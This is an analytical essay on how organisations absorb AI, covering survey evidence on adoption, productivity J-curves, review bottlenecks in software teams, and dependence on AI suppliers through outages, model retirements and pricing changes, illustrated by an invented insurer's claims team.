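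Larger organisations report using AI more widely. The Conference Board, a research group whose members are mostly large companies, surveyed 775 leaders in several countries, and 64% said their organisation used AI across several functions or had highly integrated it into daily work (Gibson, 2026, *AI is changing leadership faster than organisations are adapting*).

Redesign is much rarer. Tabarrok reports from the Census questions that 64% of firms using AI had changed nothing about the business to use it. Another 15% had trained existing staff, 15% had built new workflows, and just over 1% had hired people with AI skills. Since 18% of firms used AI at the time, fewer than 3% of all American firms had built new workflows for it. Economist Impact's *From intent to action* (2026) reports a similar share from a very different sample, 639 senior executives in London, New York, Singapore, Sydney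 and Tokyo. About 4% said their organisation was embedding AI in core processes with measurable value at scale, while 38% were still moving pilots into limited production.

A firm that deploys AI and changes nothing is not necessarily adopting it faster than it can absorb it. A shop owner who uses a chat assistant to reword adverts, for example, has nothing to redesign. The 64% figure is a concern only for firms that use AI heavily enough to need changes, and the Census results do not show how many of the 64% use it that heavily. The reported effects suggest that most do not. Two-thirds of users said that AI only augmented existing tasks, and just 2% of firms said that it had reduced their employment.

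*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* contains some evidence against the idea that adoption is outpacing what firms can absorb. Firms that used AI in more functions and tasks, and invested more in the operations around it, reported better commercial performance. This is a correlation, and firms that are doing well have more money and time for experiments. Still, if firms were spreading AI faster than they could manage, we might expect those with the broadest use to perform worst.

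### Measuring capacity

No official statistic measures organisations' capacity to absorb AI in the way the Census survey measures its use. Most of the available evidence comes from organisations that stand to gain from finding a gap between the two. The Conference Board advises its members on the problems its surveys identify. Kyocera Document Solutions, which sells office printers and document systems, sponsored the Economist Impact report and would benefit if more companies wanted to build an "AI-powered workplace".

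Gibson reports that 37% of the leaders surveyed by the Conference Board said ownership of AI-related leadership decisions was inconsistent or unclear. Among organisations where AI was highly integrated, 85% had clear ownership or formal governance, compared with 26% of those still exploring it. Either the highly integrated organisations settled who was responsible before they spread AI widely, or wide use forced them to. In both cases, unclear ownership was most common where organisations had least at stake. The other 15% of highly integrated organisations are a much better fit for the premise that adoption is running ahead, since they rely on AI without having settled who is responsible for it.

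A second Conference Board report from November 2026, *Only 11% of firms have fully planned for AI impact* (Mitchell, 2026), also covers 775 leaders. It found that 11% of companies had built AI's expected effects into workforce and financial plans across the whole business. Another 35% had done so for some functions or locations, and 34% were discussing it. Nearly 70% of leaders expected redesigning jobs, tasks or workflows to be among their main AI-related actions in the next two years. Most firms therefore intend to redesign work before they have a full plan for staffing it, though careful planning in the meantime could close this predicted gap.

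Other surveys suggest that many executives are unsure who is responsible for AI. In a survey by the consultancy Pearl Meyer, only 34% of top executives said it was consistently clear who makes decisions about AI, compared with 53% of board members (Gerut, 2026, *Companies are spending trillions on AI*). *AI Execution Puts Executive Confidence to the Test* (Pearl Meyer, 2026) gives the total sample as 116, so both groups were small, and the firm sells advice on leadership. Staff do not seem much better informed. Just 25% of American workers had heard a clear plan for AI from their employer, according to a Gallup finding cited in *Middle managers are carrying AI change that executives aren't ready to lead* (Lin, 2026).

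Training, the most obvious way to build capacity, has not kept up with access to AI. Nearly half of the executives in the Economist Impact survey said that fewer than 10% of their employees had received formal AI training in the past year. Although 88% saw AI skills as a source of competitive advantage, only 38% had a dedicated and sufficient budget for them. Mentoring was the most common training method, at 54%, while only 16% offered structured internal training.

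Low rates of formal training are weaker evidence of missing capacity than they appear, because newcomers learn much of a firm's know-how by working there, as Cohen and Levinthal point out. A handler who spends a month with a colleague learning which of the agent's proposals to question may gain more than one who takes a course in writing prompts. This is a reason to disagree with Economist Impact, which treats mentoring as informal and insufficient.

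In the report, 95% of executives rated checking the quality of AI output as very or critically important, and 24% rated their workforce highly proficient at it. The 71-point gap is easy to misread, partly because executives rated every skill on the list as important, so the 24% is more informative.

These surveys all measure capacity at a single point in time. To show that deployment is outpacing it, researchers would need to ask the same organisations the same questions at least twice. If the share of trained staff doubled while use rose by 40%, capacity would be catching up with use, even if the starting figure was low.

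### Weak returns and the productivity J-curve

Critics often cite disappointing results as a sign that firms have deployed AI before they were ready, and the results have been modest. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 90% of executives reported that AI had no effect on employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on sales per employee. They expected larger effects over the next three years, including an average productivity gain of 1.4%.

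Economists at the Federal Reserve Board reach a similar view of the whole American economy. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, but expect it to have large and lasting effects eventually. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026.

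Some analysts draw harsher conclusions from company accounts. Peck (2026), in *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI*, quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, as saying that AI has brought "zero financial payoff" to corporate America outside technology. His evidence is that revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat for the large listed companies in the S&P 500, excluding seven technology giants. Many other things affect those figures, so they cannot show that AI has had no benefit. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with some positive effect on operating profit, though that relies on managers' own judgement of the cause.

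One explanation, set out by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), is that results dip before they rise. A technology with many uses, such as electricity or AI, pays off only after firms invest in intangible assets such as new procedures and trained staff. National accounts count the cost of building these assets but mostly miss the assets themselves, so measured productivity understates true productivity at first and overstates it once the assets start to pay off.

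In the claims team, forty handlers might each settle 100 claims a quarter. The insurer takes four of them off claims for a quarter to test the agent and write rules for when to send a surveyor. The other 36 settle 3,600 claims, so measured output per handler across all forty falls from 100 to 90, although the four have produced something valuable. Once the new rules are in place, all forty work on claims and settle 4,600, or 115 each. Productivity has improved, but figures that ignore the work on the rules overstate the gain, because part of the extra output is a return on that earlier work.

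The argument is well established for earlier technologies. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16% higher than the official measure once intangible investment related to computer hardware and software is counted.

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), Kristina McElheran and colleagues looked for the same pattern in American factories, using Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021. Adopting industrial AI reduced productivity and profitability in the short run, especially at older businesses. About a third of the losses at older establishments came from abandoning structured management practices, which supports the idea that how a firm is run affects what it gets out of AI. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 grew faster over time, but this result covers only firms that survived, so the later gains may look more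 dependable than they were. The data also predate generative AI, which needs much less equipment than AI on a production line.

The J-curve is a reason for patience only if a firm is investing during the dip. The Census results suggest that most are not, since 64% of firms using AI had changed nothing. If the insurer hands out licences and leaves its process as it was, it has no hidden asset that will produce gains later, so flat results are no reason to expect a rise. The roughly 15% that built new workflows are better candidates for a J-curve. Staff may also be teaching themselves. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2025) finds that widespread informal use can coexist with limited productivity gains when firms' own investment lags. What workers learn is an intangible asset too, but it belongs mostly to them until the firm finds a way to share it.

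A column published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, indirectly supports the J-curve. Firms consistently report larger productivity gains from AI than the changes in their revenue and employment imply. The column attributes the difference to delayed output and to quality improvements not yet reflected in revenue. But the same pattern would appear if managers overestimated their gains, as Rohde's account of masking predicts.

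### Can deep adoption outrun organisational change?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a different explanation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. On this view, weak returns are to be expected at this stage and do not show that firms have made a mistake. They still want institutions to reform and society to become more resilient.

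Factories had access to electricity long before they fully adopted it. Early electric factories often replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the same shafts and belts. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Buying more motors would not have sped up this second stage.

If adoption means redesigning work, Kapoor and colleagues' argument implies that it can almost never outpace an organisation's capacity to change, because the redesign is itself a change. Only access and light use can run ahead, and these do limited damage. Coldicutt's "natural rate limiters" support this conclusion.

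But an organisation can change its work faster than it comes to understand the change. The invented insurer did so when it built its process around the agent before anyone had learned which refusals to question. Kapoor and colleagues are right that organisational change limits the pace, but managers can force some changes through quickly. They can redraw an organisation chart in a week, while staff learn to judge the new process gradually, as they work through difficult claims. Capable agents make it more likely that change will outrun understanding, because they let a firm change a process without first persuading the people who carry it out.

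New firms are another way round the limit on what organisations can absorb, because they have no old processes to redesign. Yotzov and colleagues found higher rates of AI use at younger firms. If new insurers built their work around agents from the start and took customers from established ones, the economy could change faster than existing organisations do.

In both the J-curve and Kapoor and colleagues' account, slow organisational change delays the benefits. The J-curve predicts a marked improvement at firms that are now paying for redesign, perhaps within a few years, while Kapoor and colleagues expect gains to spread as fast as institutions adapt. Comparing the 15% of firms that built new workflows with the 64% that changed nothing over time would help show which prediction is right.

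Much of the weakness in returns may simply reflect how little people had used AI. The executives' 1.5 hours a week is less than 4% of a forty-hour week. Even if AI halved the time taken by the tasks they used it for, it would have saved each executive only about 1.5 hours a week. The survey also ended in January 2026, and both the tools and the number of firms using them have changed since, so it provides little evidence about how firms with today's agents are doing.

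### Where adoption runs ahead

Access to AI exceeds what organisations can absorb almost everywhere, and the result is mostly wasted money. Peck describes an HR executive who inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the money had bought.

Organisations are adopting AI faster than they provide formal training or make responsibility for it clear, and this matters most where use is concentrated. According to Willison, Census figures to October 2026 show that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, up from around 30% in February. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 39.7% of firms in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance used AI in early May, compared with about 14% in retail. The same lack of training does more harm in insurance, where a wrongly refused claim can leave a family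 with a damaged roof, than in retail, where a business can correct a bad AI-drafted product description in a minute.

Small firms are hard to judge. Businesses with one to four employees and those with 20 to 49 use AI at about the same rate, 23–24%. In the Economist Impact survey, only 2% of leaders of firms with fewer than 250 employees reported a robust governance framework. A business with 200 staff and several sites probably needs one, but an owner who sees every piece of work may not.

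Most organisations have not begun to redesign their work around AI, so redesign cannot be running ahead of what they can absorb. It is running ahead in a minority that have built AI into important work while leaving responsibility unclear or relying on staff who cannot check the results. These surveys don't show how large that minority is, because none measured both how far firms had redesigned their work and how well the same firms' staff could still judge it.

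## What faster steps do to a whole process

Organisations often buy AI to speed up one task, such as drafting a letter or writing code. The third premise of the critics' argument is that this only moves the problem elsewhere unless the organisation also redesigns the process around the task. This reasoning is older than AI. Every process has a bottleneck, the step whose capacity limits the output of the whole. A bakery that can mix dough for 500 loaves an hour but bake only 200 will not sell more bread if it buys a faster mixer.

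### How much a faster step can save

Suppose a report takes ten days from request to delivery. Drafting takes two of them, and the other eight go on gathering information, waiting for replies, checking and approval. If an AI tool makes drafting five times faster, drafting takes 0.4 days and the whole report takes 8.4, a saving of 16%. If the checker then needs an extra day to trace the claims in a draft that nobody on the team wrote, the saving falls to 6%.

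If drafting takes two days of a ten-day process, even a tool that drafted instantly would save only two days. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If a step takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Here *p* is 0.2, so drafting five times faster would make the whole process 1.19 times faster. Drafting fifty times faster would raise that only to 1.24, so a much better model would make little difference to the delivery date.

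The person who drafts the report still gains 1.6 days for other work. If drafting was the bottleneck, the team can now finish more reports, but if checking was, the team finishes the same number and the extra drafts wait to be checked. A manager who measures only drafting time cannot tell which is the case.

Much of the time in a long process is spent waiting, which a faster tool does not shorten. DORA, a Google Cloud research programme, studies how teams build and release software. One participant in its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) worried about facing a two- or three-week process for every change to a firewall rule. An AI agent might write the new rule in a minute, but the approval would take as long as before.

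### When drafts arrive faster than reviewers can check them

Faster drafting also sends more work to the people who check it. Suppose a team can review 10 items a day on average. Items arrive at random and join a single queue, and some take longer to review than others. In the standard model of such a queue, which treats the team as one reviewer, an item spends an average of 1/(10 − arrivals per day) days waiting and under review. Multiplying that time by daily arrivals gives the average number of unfinished items.

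| Items arriving per day | Average time from arrival to finished review | Average number of unfinished items |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |
| 10 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

When arrivals rise from 8 to 9.5 a day, an increase of about 19%, the average time quadruples. Reviewers cannot save spare time from a quiet morning for a busy afternoon. A team with spare time catches up after each rush, while a team working close to its limit is still clearing one rush when the next arrives. Variation in review times also adds to the delay. If every review took the same time, the average would be 0.3 days at 8 arrivals a day and about one day at 9.5.

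AI can also make each review slower. If AI-drafted items take 10% longer to check, the team can handle only about 9.1 a day. With 8 arrivals a day, the average time rises from 0.5 to 0.9 days, and with 9.5 arrivals the queue keeps growing.

In practice, people react before a queue grows that long. Drafters hold work back, managers add reviewers, or reviewers spend less time on each item. Hurried reviews are the hardest to notice, because they shorten the queue while letting more errors through to customers. In the invented insurer's claims team, a handler who used to approve 20 payments a day and now approves 60 has a third of the time for each. An organisation therefore needs to track errors as well as waiting times to find out whether hurried reviews are keeping the queue short.

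### Evidence from software teams

Software provides the most evidence because its tools record each change and how long it waits. The premise is that AI makes the coding step faster, and the evidence on that has changed a great deal. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports the METR trial that Rohde used in his argument about masking, in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI. METR randomly chose which of the sixteen developers' own tasks they could use AI for, and the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer. The AI tools were those available from February to June 2025.

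METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new ones 4% less, although both confidence intervals included zero. METR regards these estimates as unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. In a separate progress report, METR (2026) concluded that recent models materially speed up developers.

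A later METR survey suggests larger gains but relies on people's own estimates. Respondents to METR (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR has tentative reasons to think these estimates are too high. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed.

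Coding has therefore probably become faster, though nobody has measured well by how much. METR's trials measured how long individual tasks took, so they cannot show whether teams delivered software sooner. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites records of 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work. By May 2026 the gains for individual developers had lasted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per proposed change had all grown several times faster than those gains. This supports the premise, although it does not show that the losses exceeded the gains. A team that cuts ten hours of coding by 20% still saves an hour overall if a one-hour review takes twice as long.

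DORA's 2025 survey covered nearly 5,000 technology professionals, of whom 95% used AI at work and more than 80% believed it made them more productive. Teams with higher AI use released more changes but also had more instability, which DORA measures by how many releases need immediate repair and how many are unplanned fixes. In 2024, DORA had linked AI use with fewer releases and more instability. Within a year, teams had therefore learned to turn faster coding into faster delivery, but not to keep failures down.

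DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) uses the same survey and describes a "verification tax", the effort of checking generated code that looks almost correct. AI use was not linked with less friction at work, which DORA attributes to friction moving from writing code to checking it. Of the outcomes DORA studied, AI use was most strongly linked with how effective individuals felt, and next most strongly with instability. These two estimates are in standard deviations of different survey scores, which cannot be converted into hours, so they do not support DORA's inference that developers gain more time than they lose to instability.

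A worked example from DORA shows how the cost of failed releases can offset part of the gain from faster work. A company that earns $100 million a year from its software increases its output from 50 new features a year to 56. If a third of new features succeed and each success adds 0.5% to revenue, the six extra features bring in almost $1 million. But the share of releases that fail also rises, from 5% to 6%. Each failure takes four hours to fix, and an hour of downtime costs $100,000. The yearly cost of failures rises from $1 million to about $1.34 million, which cancels about a third of the extra revenue. All these figures are assumptions, and DORA invites companies to replace them with their own.

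Other surveys also suggest that checking is the new limit. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers research by Atlassian, a maker of project management software. The share of developers who reported saving at least ten hours a week with AI fell from 68% to 26% in a year, and engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. If those reports are accurate, the checking falls on people who are expensive and hard to replace. The drop in reported savings is hard to interpret because AI tools improved during that year. Developers may have filled the saved hours with more work and stopped counting them as saved, which would also explain why METR's respondents reported rising value.

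*AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that teams studied by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, also describe pressure on reviews. Faros AI, Atlassian and JetBrains all sell products that could relieve the problems they identify, but their findings match the queue model's predictions, and DORA found the same pattern in a larger survey.

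### More hypotheses than scientists can test

A similar shift appears in science. Codreanu and co-authors, in *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The paper concludes that as some stages of research become easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

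A growing backlog of hypotheses does less harm than a growing queue of insurance claims. Nobody is waiting for a particular hypothesis, and a laboratory with 200 ideas and time to test 20 can choose better ones than a laboratory with only 20, provided it can tell which are promising. Part of the extra work is therefore in choosing. The quarter of scientists whose backlog shrank may have used AI to speed up testing as well, or to discard weak ideas. The survey relied on scientists' own impressions, but people can probably judge more easily whether a backlog has grown than how many hours a tool has saved them.

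### The written procedure and the work as done

Organisations usually plan automation from a written procedure, which rarely describes everything people do. Safety researchers distinguish "work as imagined", the version in the manual, from "work as done". Trade unions have long exploited this difference by having staff "work to rule", which means following every instruction exactly and doing nothing else, and output falls as a result.

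In the claims team, the manual might tell handlers to match each storm claim to the nearest weather station, refuse it if the station recorded no storm, and pass any payment to a colleague for approval. The actual work includes at least three things that the manual leaves out:

- **Exceptions.** A handler sends a surveyor to the hillside estate even though the sheltered weather station recorded no storm.
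- **Workarounds.** The claims system accepts only one cause of damage. When wind and a blocked gutter both contributed, handlers select "storm" and explain the rest in a free-text note.
- **Informal checks.** The colleague who approves payments recognises a builder whose invoices have been too high before, and phones the customer. The manual asks only for an approval.

An agent that follows the manual will refuse the hillside claims and will not phone anybody about the builder. Training it on past records may not help, because it could learn from the workaround to blame storms for damage partly caused by blocked gutters. The informal check is easy to lose because it had no name or budget and left no record of the overpayments it prevented. Managers who compare the new process with the manual will find that it performs every required step.

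Automating one step therefore leaves staff further along the process to deal with the problem when it appears in unusual cases. Software teams have a similar problem. DORA describes AI tools that give useful suggestions but miss a team's conventions, the history of its systems or its past incidents, because that information is scattered across systems and informal channels.

Some of the habits that the manual leaves out are not worth keeping. Some handlers may give polite callers the benefit of the doubt and treat others more harshly, and some informal checks may repeat another department's work. Automating the written version would remove these habits too, and customers might get fairer decisions. An organisation can choose which habits to keep only if it studies how people work before it automates. Watching a few dozen claims from start to finish would reveal much of this and cost little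 compared with the agent.

### Adding AI to a process or redesigning it

DORA distinguishes two responses when faster coding fails to speed up delivery, and both change more than the coding step. A team can augment its existing process, for instance by enlarging the test system to handle more code. Or it can design a new process around what AI can do, in which agents might test each change continuously and people decide only which risks to accept.

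There is fairly good evidence that the surrounding process matters. In DORA's 2025 survey, AI use had a strong positive effect on organisational performance where the internal platform (the shared tools for testing and releasing software) was good, but a negligible effect where it was poor. AI also helped more where teams practised value stream management, which means regularly mapping how work moves from an idea to the customer and using the map to find delays. DORA calls AI an "amplifier" because it increases the strengths of good organisations and the problems of struggling ones.

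These results come from people who rated their own organisation's platform, AI tools and performance at the same time. Someone who is happy at work may rate all three highly, which would produce the same pattern without any amplifying effect. DORA also belongs to Google Cloud, which sells platforms and AI. The finding that a faster step helps only if the rest of the process can keep up is still plausible, because the bottleneck arithmetic implies it.

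In the foreword to DORA's report, the researcher Gene Kim describes a generative AI pilot at the sportswear company Adidas that points the same way. Teams that could build and release software independently, with quick feedback, gained 20–30% in measures such as the number of code changes and the speed of delivering features. Teams that depended on the company's central planning system, where feedback was slow, saw little or no benefit. Adidas did not assign teams at random, and the two groups did different kinds of work. The teams that gained had organised themselves to work independently before the pilot, so the case does not show what happens when a slow team redesigns its process to use AI.

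Direct evidence on redesign is scarcer. *The Architecture of AI Transformation* argues that adding tools to existing work yields only local gains, and that lasting value requires new roles, decision rights and data systems. The paper is theoretical, and it says the deep collaboration between people and AI that it recommends is rare in practice. Allianz's Project Nemo, which cut settlement time by 80%, is a better example because Allianz built a new route for those claims instead of speeding up one step of the old one. However, the evidence is the company's own account and covers only one simple kind of claim.

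*The Architecture of AI Transformation* also describes how companies end up with redesigned processes that nobody planned or mapped. A customer service chatbot may start by drafting replies for staff. As managers come to trust it, it answers whole categories of questions by itself, and later the company removes a level of the service team. Each change looks like a small efficiency gain, so no one asks what the final arrangement needs, such as people who can take over when the chatbot fails.

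Redesigning a process from its manual repeats the manual's omissions, and is harder to undo than giving staff an AI assistant. Adding AI without redesign is reasonable when the faster step was the bottleneck, or when the aim is only to spare people a tedious task. That may be true of many of the 64% of AI-using firms in the Census survey that had changed nothing else. AI adoption outpaces what a firm can absorb when the faster step sends more work to somebody who was already busy.

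### Speeding up the checks

AI can speed up checking as well as drafting, and improvements at the bottleneck have a large effect. In the queue example, suppose AI helps reviewers handle 12 items a day instead of 10. With 9.5 items arriving each day, the average time from arrival to finished review falls from two days to 0.4. The 20% increase in reviewers' capacity more than undoes the delay caused by faster drafting.

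If a team finds that reviews are holding up its work, DORA recommends using AI to improve the reviews instead of producing more code. An AI tool could do a first review, summarise each change and point out the risky parts. Harvey (2026), in *AI is an Amplifier*, similarly urges engineering leaders to move beyond bottlenecks such as code review. Both recommendations are based on the 2025 survey, which did not test whether AI reviews shorten delivery times.

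The best evidence on how teams have adapted comes from CircleCI, which sells software for automatically testing and combining code changes. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) analyses more than 22 million automated runs from August 2026. At the start of the year, AI-written code was causing oversized changes and broken builds, and the success rate of tests on the main version of teams' code had reached a five-year low. By August that rate had recovered, tests were finishing sooner and developers were repairing broken code faster. Teams had responded to the earlier failures by adding checks to each run, without slowing the automated part of the process.

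Most of those teams were still not delivering software faster. Since the first quarter, the number of automated runs on unfinished work had risen by 40% on a typical day. CircleCI's explanation is that AI has made it easier to start work, but not nearly as easy to review and combine changes. This matches the last column of the queue table, where unfinished items increase as reviewers approach their limit. CircleCI wants customers to do more automated testing, but that gives it no obvious reason to report that most of them are not speeding up.

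A program can test whether code runs, whether the totals in an invoice add up or whether a policy was in force on a given date, and these tests can expand as fast as drafting does. Reviewers also decide whether a change is a good idea, or whether a customer's account of the damage makes sense. AI can give an opinion on such questions, but the organisation then needs a way to know when that opinion is good enough to act on.

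Using one AI system to check another also works less well if they make the same mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors. Only 4% of errors get past both if their misses are unrelated, but 20% do if they miss the same errors. Two AI systems built on the same model are likely to share more mistakes than an AI system and an experienced person, although AI reviewers may also notice things that tired people miss.

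Sorting items by difficulty may help more than checking everything twice. Suppose software settles half of the 9.5 items that arrive each day, leaving 4.75 for the reviewers. These will be the harder ones, so the team may manage only six a day instead of ten. The average time is then 0.8 days, down from two. This relies on the software identifying the difficult items, and in the claims team the hillside refusals looked easier than they were.

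AI could also help narrow the gap between the manual and the work. DORA suggests using it to find outdated documentation, summarise long discussions and detect where systems behave differently from their descriptions. The 2025 survey gives some indirect support for this, because AI did more for individual effectiveness and code quality in organisations that had connected it to internal data, which could include code, work records and notes of past decisions. An insurer could connect AI to its emails, call recordings and surveyors' bookings. An AI agent that read them might notice that the team sent surveyors to one hillside far more often than the manual required, and the insurer could then ask the handlers why before any of them left.

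## Dependence on one AI product

An AI agent that has processed an insurer's emails, call recordings and surveyors' bookings is more useful than one that has processed only the manual, but harder to replace. The critics' fourth premise is that building work around one product leaves staff unable to do without it. They often call this dependence "coupling", a word that covers at least three different problems.

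### Three problems called coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complex systems in the 1980s, used the term "tight coupling" for systems with no slack between steps, where a fault spreads before anyone can act. The claims team could have this problem even with software it wrote itself. If the program paid each claim as soon as it passed the checks, and somebody entered the wrong excess for one type of policy, the insurer might overpay 300 customers in one morning. But the handlers would understand the mistake at once, and they could pay claims by hand that afternoon.

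Technology dependence can exist without tight coupling. Suppose every proposal from the agent waits a day for an experienced handler, which gives the team time to catch a fault, but the claim files, letters and surveyors' diary exist only inside the supplier's product. If the supplier withdrew the product, the handlers could not open a claim, even though they would still know how to settle one.

Staff can also know how to use the tool without understanding the task. The insurer could replace its agent with any of three rivals within a week, and its process has slack because payments still wait a day. New handlers may be good at getting proposals out of the agent, but they cannot tell whether a refusal on the hillside estate is right, and changing supplier would not fix that.

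A delay before payment reduces tight coupling, a second supplier reduces dependence on the first, and practice on real claims teaches staff the task. These measures address different problems, so an insurer that chooses the wrong one will still have the problem it started with.

### How dependence forms

Dependence usually builds up through a series of sensible decisions. The claims team writes prompts, the instructions that tell the model what to do. When the agent's letters sound harsh, somebody adds a sentence asking for a gentler tone. After a year the prompts contain dozens of such corrections, all written for one model. The team also tests the model on past claims with known answers and adjusts the prompts until it passes. A rival model may need different corrections, and the team can find out which ones only by repeating the work.

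The insurer then connects the agent to its policy database, weather records and payment system. These integrations follow the supplier's technical rules, which can change. In October 2026, for instance, Anthropic released a new version of its API, the interface other software uses to access its models. That version rejects three settings developers had used to control how much a model's answers vary.

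The product then accumulates the agent's case notes and the handlers' corrections, perhaps in a form that no other product can read. The insurer may also pay to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the insurer's own claims. The supplier keeps the fine-tuned model, and OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models on the same date as the models they are based on.

Handlers stop keeping their own notes because the agent summarises every file, and nobody updates the old list of surveyors. The insurer then signs a three-year contract in return for a discount, so leaving early would mean paying two suppliers at once.

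### When a product fails, changes or disappears

A supplier's outage is the most obvious risk. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at once. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, for about half an hour, and a second period of errors followed. Infrastructure trouble at Anthropic affected Claude's website, coding tool and API. Some Grok services failed for about three and a half hours, and SpaceXAI, Grok's developer, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. Outages are common, but it is unusual for all three services to go down together, as Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway*.

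Most insurers could wait a few hours. The episode is more worrying for firms that keep a second supplier as a backup. If two suppliers each fail 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both are down for less than an hour a year. If they fail for the same reason, both could be down for more than 80 hours. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* raises the possibility of a hidden shared dependency, though the suppliers have identified no common cause. Shared dependencies certainly exist. In November 2025, a failure at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT and other services around the world, as Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) recount in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*

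Suppliers also retire models. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company told developers on 14 April 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. It withdrew both on 15 June, after which any request to them failed. Make, which links apps into automated workflows, warned in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow step using either model would stop working. It suggested replacing Sonnet 4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has promised to keep only until February 2027. A firm that followed this advice might therefore have to move again eight months later.

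An AI product can become more expensive to use without a change in its subscription price. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, gave its business customers extra usage credits in June, July and August 2026. When the promotion ended, the monthly credits included with each Business seat fell from $30 to $19, and with each Enterprise seat from $70 to $39, while the subscription price stayed the same, according to DevTools Review's *GitHub Copilot's Included Credits Drop on 1 September 2026* (2026). A company with 200 Enterprise seats lost $6,200 of included usage a month. Light users may not have noticed, but teams that had built agents into their daily work over the summer had to pay more or use them less. GitHub had presented the extra credits as temporary, so this is a fairly mild case, but it shows how a team can come to depend on a product at a price the supplier does not intend to keep.

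A supplier can also withdraw a feature that customers have built on. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. In July it did the same for organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 no customer will be able to start a new fine-tuning job. Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. OpenAI also set 30 November 2026 as the end date for its stored prompts, its testing dashboard and Agent Builder, a tool for building agents. Customers had almost six months' notice, but they had to rebuild the prompts and tests they relied on. OpenAI advised them to move the prompts into their own software, which should make it easier to change supplier later.

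Governments can cut off access too. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in April 2023, and *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky of how 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub responded. Experienced developers were no less productive overall, though slightly slower at simple tasks such as debugging. Less experienced developers produced more and better work without ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025) points out that a ban is useful to researchers because everybody loses access at once, whereas people choose when to adopt a tool. But ChatGPT was less than six months old, and few teams had reorganised their work around it, so a ban on today's coding agents could have a much larger effect.

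### Retesting work before a deadline

The retirement of an AI model can strain an organisation that depends on it. Suppose an insurer runs 60 workflows on one model, and the supplier announces its retirement. Staff must run each workflow on the replacement, compare the results with the old ones and correct the prompts. At three person-days per workflow, the job takes 180 person-days. Six people who know the work would need 30 working days, and three would need 60.

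Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026 and withdrew it on 30 November, with 42 weekdays in between. If an organisation had 60 workflows that used the model, and each took three person-days to retest, six people would have finished with 12 weekdays to spare. Three people would have retested 42 workflows, and the other 18 would have stopped or run untested on a new model.

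The table applies the same calculation to other retirements. It counts the weekdays between the two dates and ignores public holidays.

| Model | Notice | Retirement | Weekdays between | Three people (need 60) | Six people (need 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 21 January 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 128 | 68 to spare | 98 to spare |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 53 | 7 short | 23 to spare |
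| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 43 | 17 short | 13 to spare |
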